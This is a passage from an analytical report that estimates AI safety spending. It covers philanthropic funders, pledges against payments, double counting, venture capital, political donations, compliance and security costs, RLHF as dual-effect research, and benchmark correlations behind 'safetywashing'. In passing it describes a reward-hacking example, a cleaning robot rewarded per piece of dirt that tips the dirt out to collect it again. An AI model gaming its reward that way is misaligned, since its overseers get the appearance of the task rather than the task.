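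The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $20 million for safety research over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. If both funders split their money evenly between the two years, $2.5 million of the $10 million that McAleese attributed to the NSF in 2024 was philanthropic money. A newer programme, AI Forge, run by the NSF and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for one year of work on subjects such as interpretability and control. Its topics are similar to the private funders', but the bulletin lists it separately and leaves it out of the table.

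### Pledges and payments

Totals based on pledges and totals based on payments can be far apart. For the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, there are at least five figures to choose from:

- **$167 billion** is the value of its OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).
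- **$25 billion** is what it expects to invest "in the years ahead" in life sciences and in what it calls AI resilience, as Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, explains.
- **$1 billion** is the total of the commitments it approved over eight months of 2026, across all its programmes. It had paid out several hundred million dollars of this by December, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the foundation's tax filing.
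- **$130 million** is the approximate value of the AI resilience grants that the foundation was finalising in June 2026.
- **$41 million** is what it gave to more than 200 organisations in 2025.

Manifund put the foundation's AI safety giving at zero for 2025 and estimated $250 million for 2026. As of 1 November the foundation hadn't published a list of its resilience grants, so the estimate goes well beyond the only specific figure available. The value of the shares is the least useful of these numbers for measuring current spending. Forecasts for the whole field have the same problem. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, starts from an estimate of $370 billion in philanthropic assets, then asks how much donors could sell, how much they would give away and how much of that would reach AI safety.

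Some promised funding is never paid. The Navigation Fund, a foundation created by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that the fund had given this money, and the statement is no longer on the fund's website. The FTX Future Fund promised large sums in 2022, a few months before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. McAleese estimated that it gave $32 million to AI safety, counting donations only up to 1 August because recipients had to return many of the later ones.

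Having too few grantmakers can also delay payments. Muehlhauser writes that when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year.

### Grants that last several years

Coefficient Giving recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, in addition to its two-year grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research. The two grants add about $138 million to the funder's commitments but pay for only about $58 million of work a year.

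If a funder commits the same amount every year, this makes little difference, because old grants fill the gap left by the unspent part of new ones. It matters a great deal when commitments are growing quickly. Suppose recipients spend half of each year's commitments in that year and half in the next. With Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2025 and 2026, their spending in 2026 is

(351 + 1,000) / 2 ≈ $676 million

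which is about a third less than the headline figure. With grants spread evenly over three years, and $168 million committed in 2024, spending in 2026 falls to about $506 million.

Smaller funders' totals are also hard to convert to annual spending. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to a new AI safety fund over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year. Manifund reasonably counted about $10 million of this for 2026. The chip company NVIDIA offered British researchers computing time "valued at $250 million" over five years, or $50 million a year if that valuation is fair. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes an industry-backed fund of more than $10 million set up in 2023. Entering the full amount for both 2024 and 2025 would count the same money twice.

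### Regrants

Double counting also happens when money passes through several organisations. Coefficient Giving awarded BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot also makes grants. If a list includes both the award and BlueDot's grants, some of the money appears twice. It could appear a third time if the final recipient reports its income. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, for example, announces commitments to a research nonprofit from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. An analyst can count what funders give or what research groups receive, but shouldn't add the two.

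McAleese removed one such overlap by subtracting Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund from the Open Philanthropy total. Manifund leaves overlaps in and argues that they don't substantially change the overall picture. The known cases support this. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's work, also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and about $5 million for the first round at Lightcone Commons, a new platform where evaluators advise several donors at once. BlueDot's grants, the Long-Term Future Fund's money for Lightcone and the Tactical Opportunities Fund's grants through Manifund add about $17 million. Even if all of this money is counted twice, the overlap is around $50 million, less than 3% of the total for 2026.

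Longview Philanthropy's total is harder to assess. It mainly advises wealthy donors, so some of the $200 million it hoped to direct in 2026 might also appear in other funds' records.

### Whole budgets

A funder's annual total often covers more than AI. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, said it planned to give up to $100 million in 2026 across all its focus areas, including AI, animal welfare and democracy. Manifund entered the full $100 million in its bulletin, although it says it considers only AI safety grants. Longview's published figure of more than $75 million for 2025 also covers all of its giving, but Manifund used a different statement for Longview and entered $60 million.

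Much more has to be deducted from the OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets to help researchers prevent and treat disease. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) announced $50 million for 163 local nonprofits through the People-First AI Fund, which, despite its name, supports community services, the arts and journalism. Even the resilience programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models, and nobody outside the foundation knows how it will divide the money.

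Three corrections lower the bulletin's sum for 2026 by roughly a quarter, to about $1.36 billion, without changing what counts as AI safety. Using $676 million for Coefficient Giving removes $324 million, using the $130 million in known resilience grants for the OpenAI Foundation removes $120 million, and taking out the possible overlaps removes $50 million. The true figure could be lower, because other funders make multi-year grants too, or higher, because the corrected sum still omits government institutes, company teams and private gifts.

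### Venture capital

Investors also put money into companies that sell safety products, such as tools that test AI models or monitor them in use. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026) counted $369 million of this investment in 2024, $626 million in 2025 and $439 million in the first five months of 2026. The count includes publicly disclosed equity rounds of at least $300,000 in companies whose core activity is reducing harms and failures from AI systems. New Market Pitch sells reports on this market, so it has an interest in making the market look large. Adding the 2025 figure to the $566 million in the funder bulletin would more than double that total.

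A few companies account for most of the money. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, and LMArena, which compares models' performance, each raised $150 million in early 2026. WitnessAI, which sells monitoring tools, raised $58 million. Goodfire's research overlaps with work that philanthropists fund. LMArena's rankings also help companies choose and sell the most capable models. Without LMArena, the total for early 2026 would be a third lower.

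The investors expect a return and the customers mostly want products that work, so most of this money probably doesn't count under the primary-purpose test, though a company like Goodfire would be a borderline case. Someone who cares about effects could reasonably include the part that pays for useful research. Either way, the amount raised doesn't measure yearly safety spending, because a company may take years to use $150 million and will spend some of it on sales and marketing. When McAleese included Conjecture, he used an estimate of its safety team's yearly cost, $1.2–5.5 million, rather than the $25 million it had raised. If he had counted investment in Anthropic, the more than $7 billion it had raised by then would have been far larger than any other item.

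Coefficient Giving has begun to invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, but by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy grants could affect. According to the malaria charity, Coefficient Giving expects to have invested several hundred million dollars in such companies by the end of 2027. An analyst who relies on grant labels could record the whole transaction as spending on malaria, even though the cash pays for AI or biosecurity work. An analyst who adds the investment and the donation together would count the same money twice.

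### Political spending

Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI safety money floods into political races* that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races in the current US election cycle. The total includes donations by researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research, among others. It also includes Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, which had raised $11.7 million. Some of the $48 million may not have been spent yet, since Curi gives what this group raised rather than what it spent.

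An election cycle lasts two years, so the yearly average is $24 million, although campaigns spend most heavily just before a vote. Including this money would raise the bulletin's 2026 total of $1.85 billion by at most 3%. It would have raised McAleese's total of $111 million by a much larger percentage.

The argument for counting political donations is that a law requiring safety tests could reduce risk more than another research grant. But a donation to a candidate also pays to promote the candidate's other positions. Several donors told Curi that they mainly feared the AI industry would frighten politicians into silence. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor, started giving after he saw the fundraising of Leading the Future, a pro-industry group that still had more than $31 million in the middle of 2026. To measure the net political effort to make AI safer, a reader might subtract what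 such groups spend. A ratio of AI safety spending to climate spending that includes these donations should also include political spending on climate.

### The estimates side by side

The totals below overlap, so adding them together would count some money more than once.

| Estimate | Period | Total | Includes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar | 2016 | $6.6 million | Work explicitly on existential risk from AI, including company researchers | Near-term policy, mainstream computer science |
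| McAleese | 2024 | $111 million | Grants from major funders and the NSF | Company teams, government institutes, most universities |
| A reader of McAleese's overview | 2024, projected | $189 million | Major funders, company teams, UK taskforce | Universities |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | Its own commitments to technical safety, security and field-building | All other funders |
| Manifund, rows added | 2025 | $566 million | Giving by the main AI safety funders | Companies' and governments' own work, investment, politics |
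| Manifund, rows added | 2026, expected | $1.85 billion | As for 2025, with more funders and some pledges | As for 2025 |
| *Announcing Trace* | 2003 to August 2026 | $2.8 billion | Recorded grants and rough estimates | Grants not yet found |
| New Market Pitch | 2025 | $626 million | Investment in companies that sell safety products | Grants, small or undisclosed rounds |
| Curi | Current US election cycle | $48 million | Political money from safety groups and donors | Research and other grants |

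## Alignment, ethics, security, compliance and content moderation

Almost everyone counts alignment research as AI safety spending, but people disagree about AI ethics, security, legal compliance and content moderation. The table below gives rough yearly amounts that each of these four could add to a narrow count. The baseline is the corrected funder bulletin's $1.36 billion for 2026, which covers only philanthropy but is the closest available figure to a narrow count. The middle column includes work that plausibly aims at catastrophic risk from AI, and the last column includes everything in the category with a usable figure. Euros are converted at about $1.16.

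| Category | Aimed at catastrophic risk | Whole category |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research missing from funder lists | $84–250 million | $84–250 million |
| Ethics | close to zero | at least $22 million |
| Security | up to $104 million | about $70 billion |
| Compliance | $7–134 million | $230 million to $3.8 billion |
| Content moderation | up to $70 million | about $7 billion |

Including the middle column would raise the baseline by 7% to 41%. Including the last column would make it more than fifty times as large, mostly because of ordinary cybersecurity spending.

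### Alignment

Alignment research includes training methods, ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check, and interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which has a pooled fund of more than £27 million, is a clear example. It passes the primary-purpose test because its main purpose is to make AI systems safe. The main argument against counting all alignment research is that companies also need obedient models to have a product they can sell, which the next section discusses.

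Funder lists also miss a lot of this research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It uses a language model to sort them by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The safety class contains 2,328 papers. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to an organisation or funder on the study's list of safety groups, compared with only 150 of the 954 from 2026 that could be checked.

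The other 84% presumably relied on university budgets, general research grants or companies outside the field. There were 999 safety papers in 2026, so about 840 had no link to a listed group. Those papers would have cost $84 million at $100,000 each, or about $250 million at $300,000 each. Both per-paper costs are guesses, but even the lower total is above the top of McAleese's range for universities. The count of 999 leaves out NeurIPS 2026, which makes it too low, but the authors acknowledge that it can include papers with only a vague connection to realistic AI risks.

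### Ethics

AI ethics covers harms from AI systems such as discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and bad working conditions. Programmes in this field can be small. When the British government's Fairness Innovation Challenge opened in 2023, it offered companies up to £400,000 to develop ways to reduce bias in AI systems.

Safety and ethics researchers have argued for years about which of these problems deserve attention and money. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes critics who attribute bad intentions to the founders of AI safety, and others who dismiss ethics as irrelevant to humanity's long-term future. To see how much the two fields differ, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, most of them from the websites of 35 laboratories and other groups.

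The ethics papers dealt mostly with bias, unfair decisions and people's ability to challenge them. The safety papers dealt more with badly specified systems, weak monitoring and loss of control. But both sets of papers covered explaining AI decisions, unreliable benchmarks and gaps in regulation, and the wording of their abstracts has become more similar over time. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that the wording may have converged partly because researchers use AI to write, which makes scientific prose more alike.

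In an earlier paper, *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue for a broad definition. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, while only a few discussed existential risk directly. They argue that equating AI safety with existential risk drives away researchers who don't share that concern and creates resistance to safety measures among people who doubt predictions of existential risk. They also think a wider definition could bring the field more money.

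The review's evidence supports a wide definition less strongly than it first appears to. The search covered papers whose titles, abstracts or keywords contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and engineers use "robust" for systems that cope with noisy data. It ended in November 2023 and mostly left out preprints and online forums, where much of the work on catastrophic risk first appears. The review shows that many engineers do safety work without any interest in extinction, but it can't show how large a share of the field they make up.

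Official reports on AI also cover a wide range of risks. The first International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025, covers bias, privacy and jobs along with biological weapons and loss of control. The second, from February 2026, includes effects on jobs and on people's autonomy.

It remains unclear whether ethics work reduces catastrophic risk. The argument that some of it does is that it could help prevent social instability. Mass unemployment, political deepfakes or autonomous weapons could lead to assassinations, failed states or war between great powers, and people would handle dangerous AI badly under those conditions. In a separate paper, Kasirzadeh similarly argues that smaller AI harms could accumulate and weaken political and economic institutions until a further shock makes them collapse.

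This is a reasonable argument for counting some research on misinformation and unemployment, but a much weaker one for counting most research on fairness. A method that stops a bank's software from discriminating against loan applicants is valuable, but it is hard to see how it would help prevent a global catastrophe.

A narrow count would therefore include almost none of this work. A broad count would include the 1,770 conference papers, which average about 220 a year over eight years. At $100,000 per paper, they cost about $22 million a year. This figure is a minimum because it leaves out journals, campaign groups and most research on labour.

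### Security

"AI security" can mean companies protecting their own models from theft, defenders trying to stop attacks that people carry out with AI, or ordinary cybersecurity at any organisation.

A model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the file can run the model and remove its safeguards. Protecting the weights reduces catastrophic risk if the model could help someone build a biological weapon, but a company would guard such an expensive asset anyway. The extra-cost rule would count only the spending on protection beyond what the company's commercial interests require, a figure that AI companies rarely publish.

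#### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's programme for defending software shows how hard the second activity is to classify. In April 2026 the company gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, early access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, $2.5 million of the donations went to two open-source security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants in June.

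The two sums aren't equivalent. Anthropic charged participants $125 per million tokens (word fragments) the model produced, so $100 million in credits would buy 800 billion tokens of output. Supplying the computing power presumably costs Anthropic less than that price, and the company might have had trouble selling all that capacity elsewhere. An analyst who counts the full $104 million is treating a discount on Anthropic's own product as a grant.

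The case for counting the programme is that attackers will eventually have models as good as Mythos Preview. Fixing flaws before then reduces the harm AI can do, and an attack on power grids or water systems could be catastrophic. However, the flaws would exist without AI, and many participants are rich companies repairing their own products. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched. Anthropic also makes money from the same technology. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a further $35 million in credits for open-source security and the use of the successor model in a product that scans paying customers' code.

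By the effect test, the results so far are modest. Participants had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. In its separate work on open-source software, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws by 2 November and knew of 629 that had been repaired, about 12%. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported a lower count of 217 by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. These figures are weak evidence about repairs that companies made to their own private code. But when it launched a follow-up programme in October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough.

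Someone who thinks an AI-assisted cyberattack could be a global catastrophe might count all $104 million for 2026, while someone who sees Glasswing as product promotion might count only the donations, or nothing. The $35 million in later credits would mostly fall outside 2026, since Anthropic planned to start with a few pilot grants.

Spending on ordinary cybersecurity, the third activity, is so large that including it would make the total meaningless. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites an estimate of €60.2 billion a year just for complying with the EU's cybersecurity rules. The estimate may be too high, because it comes from DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association that wants lighter regulation, but even a tenth of it would be more than four times the baseline.

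#### From "Safety" to "Security"

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* recalled that Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the institute in 2023, had wanted it to study everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and also quoted the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, as saying that the institute's work "won't change".

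Both could be true if the institute had never done much on bias. Kyle made that claim in a statement to legislators, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). It said the new name better fit the priorities the team had always had, and cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge as the government's work on discrimination. Others saw a real change, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology. He said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

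An analyst who searches budgets for the words "AI safety" would drop the whole institute from the total after the renaming, even if every employee kept doing the same job. Under the primary-purpose test, an analyst would classify each team separately. A narrow count would include testing whether models can help build biological weapons, but not the criminal misuse team that Kyle announced with the renaming, which works on fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

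### Compliance

Many of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that assesses students or decides whether people are creditworthy. Companies that provide these systems must manage risks, keep records and test for accuracy. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) puts the maximum cost at €100–500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification.

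Opponents of the law have published much larger figures. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated €31 billion over five years. It relied on a study that CEPS, a Brussels research institute, had helped to write, which found that compliance could add 17% to the cost of an AI system. According to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), the Center had apparently applied the 17% to all AI investment. CEPS assumed that only about 10% of systems would be high-risk, and noted that many companies already did some of what the law required.

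The 10% correction alone reduces €31 billion to €3.1 billion, or €620 million a year. That is close to the top of the Commission's range with verification included, so the two estimates mostly differ in how many systems they cover. DIGITALEUROPE's more recent figure of €3.3 billion a year is still more than five times the corrected annual figure.

The Commission's figures also depend on technical standards that companies can follow. For a world without those standards it estimated a 34% increase in costs, based on a survey of companies. A fifth of respondents expected an increase of more than 80%, 13% expected 50–80%, and 27% expected 20–50%. The rest gave no figure. Taking 80% for the first group and the midpoints for the other two gives

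0.20 × 80 + 0.133 × 65 + 0.267 × 35 ≈ 34

so the Commission seems to have treated the 40% who gave no answer as expecting no increase. Among those who did answer, the average is about 57%.

Estimates for a single company vary just as much. CEPS estimated that a new quality management system costs €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) contrasted the Commission's compliance figure of €319,000 with an industry figure of €600,000, which adds dedicated staff, outside certification and 10–20% of managers' time. An analysis on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform gives €301,200 for a small firm by one method and about €4 million by another, which takes a share of the AI market's value.

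Little of the spending needed to comply with the rules for high-risk AI systems is due yet. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) reports that lawmakers have postponed the rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into products. For these rules, a 2026 total should include only what companies have spent on preparing.

The best argument for counting compliance is that the law makes companies do safety work they would otherwise skip. Whether that work concerns catastrophic risk depends on the rule. Checking a credit-scoring system for errors, for example, protects borrowers. The Commission estimates that another duty, to teach staff about AI, could cost up to €222.75 million a year. Most of that would go to training ordinary office workers. The Commission also concluded that this duty didn't achieve its aim and proposed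 to drop it.

Spending to comply with the Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models has a stronger case for counting as AI safety spending, because developers must assess and reduce large-scale risks such as help with building weapons. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with an early draft of the rules for general-purpose models would cost 0.07–1.34% of the cost of building one. Its assumptions included five full-time staff for three months and a second outside evaluation after a failed first one. If companies built ten models a year at $1 billion each, compliance would cost $7–134 million a year. The true cost is probably nearer the bottom of that range, because five salaries are a smaller share of the cost of a more expensive model. The rules add even less spending for developers who would have tested their models anyway.

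### Content moderation

Large platforms employ trust-and-safety staff to remove illegal or abusive posts, catch fraud and protect children. Budgets for this work can exceed all funding for alignment. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the US Senate in January 2024 that the company had spent around $5 billion on safety and security in the previous year. At the same hearing, TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, said he expected the company to spend more than $2 billion on trust and safety in 2024. Together these sums are about five times the baseline for 2026. Both companies had reason to present large numbers, because senators accused them of neglecting children.

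Most spending on content moderation goes towards limiting harm that people do to one another. Moderators would have to remove scams and violent videos even if nobody had invented AI. Platforms use AI to find such posts, but here AI is a safety tool rather than the source of the danger. Similarly, spending on AI that detects tumours is health spending rather than AI safety spending.

Some content moderation concerns harm from AI systems. Moderators now deal with deepfakes and automated propaganda, and the algorithms that choose what users see are also AI. If these can destabilise a country, the argument about social instability applies to them too. But the platforms don't publish a separate figure for this work. If it were 1% of the $7 billion, it would add $70 million.

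The case for including moderation in a narrow count is stronger when AI companies do it. A chatbot's developer has to stop people from using it to plan a cyberattack or grow a dangerous virus, and the same team may also block spam and sexual content. When Anthropic made its model Claude Fable 5 broadly available, it used a content filter to guard against serious misuse, blocking requests that could help attackers as well as defenders.

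### Safety's share of research papers

Several researchers have counted papers instead of budgets. The best-known figure, that about 2% of AI research is about safety, comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 safety-related articles from 2017 to 2022, and ETO's later *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. The number of these articles more than quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, but AI research as a whole also grew, and the safety share stayed at about 2%.

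ETO's counts include any research that focuses on making AI systems do their job with few harmful side effects. That covers bias, explainability and coping with noisy data as well as alignment, so ETO counts much of the fairness research that a narrow count would exclude. It leaves out most research on privacy and public policy, and the use of AI to detect hackers. It also leaves out research on indirect effects, and gives the example of an article on how AI might eventually destabilise some governments, which is the kind of work that the argument about social instability supports.

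Centre staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, and ETO trained a program to imitate their judgements. A small error rate can matter when a subject is rare. If 1% of AI articles were about safety, and the program found all of them but also wrongly included 1% of the rest, the measured share would be about 2%. ETO warns that false positives occur and that its figures are estimates.

The choice of papers also affects the result. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that safety made up 5% of the AI papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021, while ETO's worldwide figure was 2%. The conference study described above defines safety more strictly than ETO, putting fairness and reliability in separate categories, yet it finds a higher share of 4.2%. It covers only three leading conferences and a later period. The share at those conferences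 rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, so most of the difference probably comes from which papers and years were counted.

To see the effect of the definition alone, one can recount the same 55,794 conference papers.

| What counts as safety | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 of the study's safety topics | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Without interpretability | 1,671 | 3.0% |
| Without interpretability or alignment training | 1,214 | 2.2% |
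| Only oversight, monitoring, dangerous abilities, deception, control, deliberately misaligned test models and biological risk | 323 | 0.6% |

Removing the two largest topics halves the share. The last row includes only the topics most closely tied to catastrophic risk, and its total is a seventh of the full count.

Even a perfect count of papers would be a poor guide to spending. The study found only nine papers on control, which means preventing an AI system from doing harm even if it has the wrong goals. But Redwood Research, which specialises in control, is due to receive about $35 million a year from Coefficient Giving alone. Researchers in this area publish much of their work as preprints, reports and blog posts, which a count of conference papers leaves out.

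## Research that makes AI both safer and more capable

AI companies can't easily sell a model that ignores instructions, so much of the research that makes models do what people want also makes them better products. This is dual-effect work, meaning it makes AI systems both safer and more capable. Because the same experiments produce both results, a company's accounts don't list the cost of safety separately.

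*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) contrasts AI with ordinary computing, where people can usually tell improvements in speed from improvements in security. If speed and security were as entangled as safety and capability are in AI, someone could present a faster program as progress in security.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The usual procedure has three steps:

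1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).
3. Developers adjust the original model so that its answers get higher scores, usually with a penalty if its writing drifts too far from what it was before.

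By this formula, people should prefer an answer that scores two points more than its rival about 88% of the time.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as alignment research. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a numerical reward, but people find it hard to write a formula that covers everything they want. If designers reward a cleaning robot for each piece of dirt it picks up, it can get more reward by tipping the dirt out and starting again. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without writing a formula for one. They had people repeatedly choose between two short video clips of the robot's movements.

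Companies had a similar problem with language models. A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Companies use human ratings to train it to answer. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a small model trained with human feedback to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used the same method to train ChatGPT, released later that year, and the method soon became standard in training commercial chatbots.

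The ratings don't separate safety from capability. A rater may prefer one answer because it refuses to explain how to make a poison and another because it gets the mathematics right, and the reward model learns from both choices. Ren and colleagues describe the objection that people prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences makes models generally smarter. Critics also complain that companies have reduced human values to preferences about commercial tasks such as completing code and summarising documents. Supporters reply that safety requires people to be able to direct a system towards particular goals, which is different from the system being capable.

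Some people doubt that RLHF has reduced risk at all. A commenter on *how to talk about reasons why agi might not be near* quoted a guess that RLHF research had removed an obstacle to selling AI, greatly increased investment, and perhaps started an arms race between Microsoft and Google. If so, the research might have reduced safety overall, even though the researchers were trying to help. Whether the guess is right depends on how long companies would otherwise have taken to make chatbots useful, which nobody can observe.

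### What one technique does to a count

Keyword searches of preprint titles and abstracts show roughly how fast RLHF spread. The table compares a search for RLHF, reward models and closely related methods with a search for phrases specific to AI safety. The safety search counts each paper once.

| Year | Papers on RLHF and related methods | Papers on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | 351 |
| 2022 | 43 | 427 |
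| 2023 | 275 | 890 |
| 2024 | 1,010 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 1,777 | 3,813 |

The safety and RLHF searches overlap to an unknown extent. If the safety search returned every RLHF paper, removing them would cut the 2025 total by 47%, to 2,036. If it returned none, adding them would raise the total by 47%, to 5,590. In 2021, removing or adding the RLHF papers would have changed the total by only about 7%.

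The decision also affects how fast the field seems to have grown. The number of safety papers increased almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025. If that total includes all the RLHF papers, the number of other papers grew only about sixfold.

These searches probably miss some early papers, because researchers had not yet settled on the name. They also return many later papers whose authors only wanted a better chatbot. The effect is smaller in the conference study from the previous section, which sorted papers by topic. Alignment training made up 457 of its 2,328 safety papers, about a fifth.

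The method became harder to classify as it succeeded. A label test would have counted much of this research in 2017, when its authors described it as alignment, but would miss much of the similar work that product teams do now. The OECD's rule for pilot plants suggests a better approach. Developing the method and studying where it fails would count as safety research, but using it routinely to finish a commercial model would not.

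Grants to organisations that work on both AI safety and capability are also hard to classify, and the sums are larger. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical AI safety in 2017 came to $43.2 million, including a single $30 million grant for general support to OpenAI, which worked on both. Without that grant, the total falls to $13.2 million.

### Do safety scores just follow capability?

Ren and colleagues tried to use measurement instead of argument to decide which research is really about safety. They used the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined each model's 12 results into one capability score, weighting the tests so that the scores varied as much as possible between models. This weighted combination, called the first principal component, accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

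They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. Their measure was Spearman's correlation, which without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A result of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. The researchers set every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

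| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving good answers in conversation | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Winning users' votes against another model | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
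| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting computer-generated attacks | GCG | −28.4% |
| Behaving ethically in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Several safety benchmarks were therefore at least as close to general capability as ordinary capability tests are. Results were similar for the amount of computing used in training, where the researchers could find or estimate it. It had a correlation of 91.6% with QuALITY scores and 81.6% with ETHICS scores.

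Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability and computing power, so a developer could improve its scores on these just by training a larger model. They call presenting such gains as progress on safety "safetywashing". For example, Google DeepMind reported part of the bias benchmark BBQ as a safety measure. The benchmark's creators had included that part only for comparison, and scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

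LMArena, the company behind the Chatbot Arena ranking, raised money in early 2026. Chatbot Arena's correlation of 62.1% also supports counting much of that money as investment in measuring which models are best.

A research topic's name is a poor guide to how strongly it correlates with capability. ANLI and GCG both measure robustness against attack. ANLI is an older test made of questions chosen to fool language models, and GCG tests whether a model can be made to produce harmful content. ANLI had a correlation of 81.5% with capability, while GCG's was negative. An analyst who listed "robustness" as a qualifying activity would count research on both.

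The choice of formula can affect how closely a measure of calibration tracks accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Across language models, one common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it rewards both accuracy and calibration. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

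Using these benchmark results to classify spending takes more care, because the study compared models with one another, and a large model can beat a small one on a safety test for reasons unrelated to safety research. A researcher who keeps the model fixed and improves only its training may still have found a real safety method. Ren and colleagues accept this for the Brier score, which can be useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model. They worry that people ignore such limits once a benchmark becomes popular.

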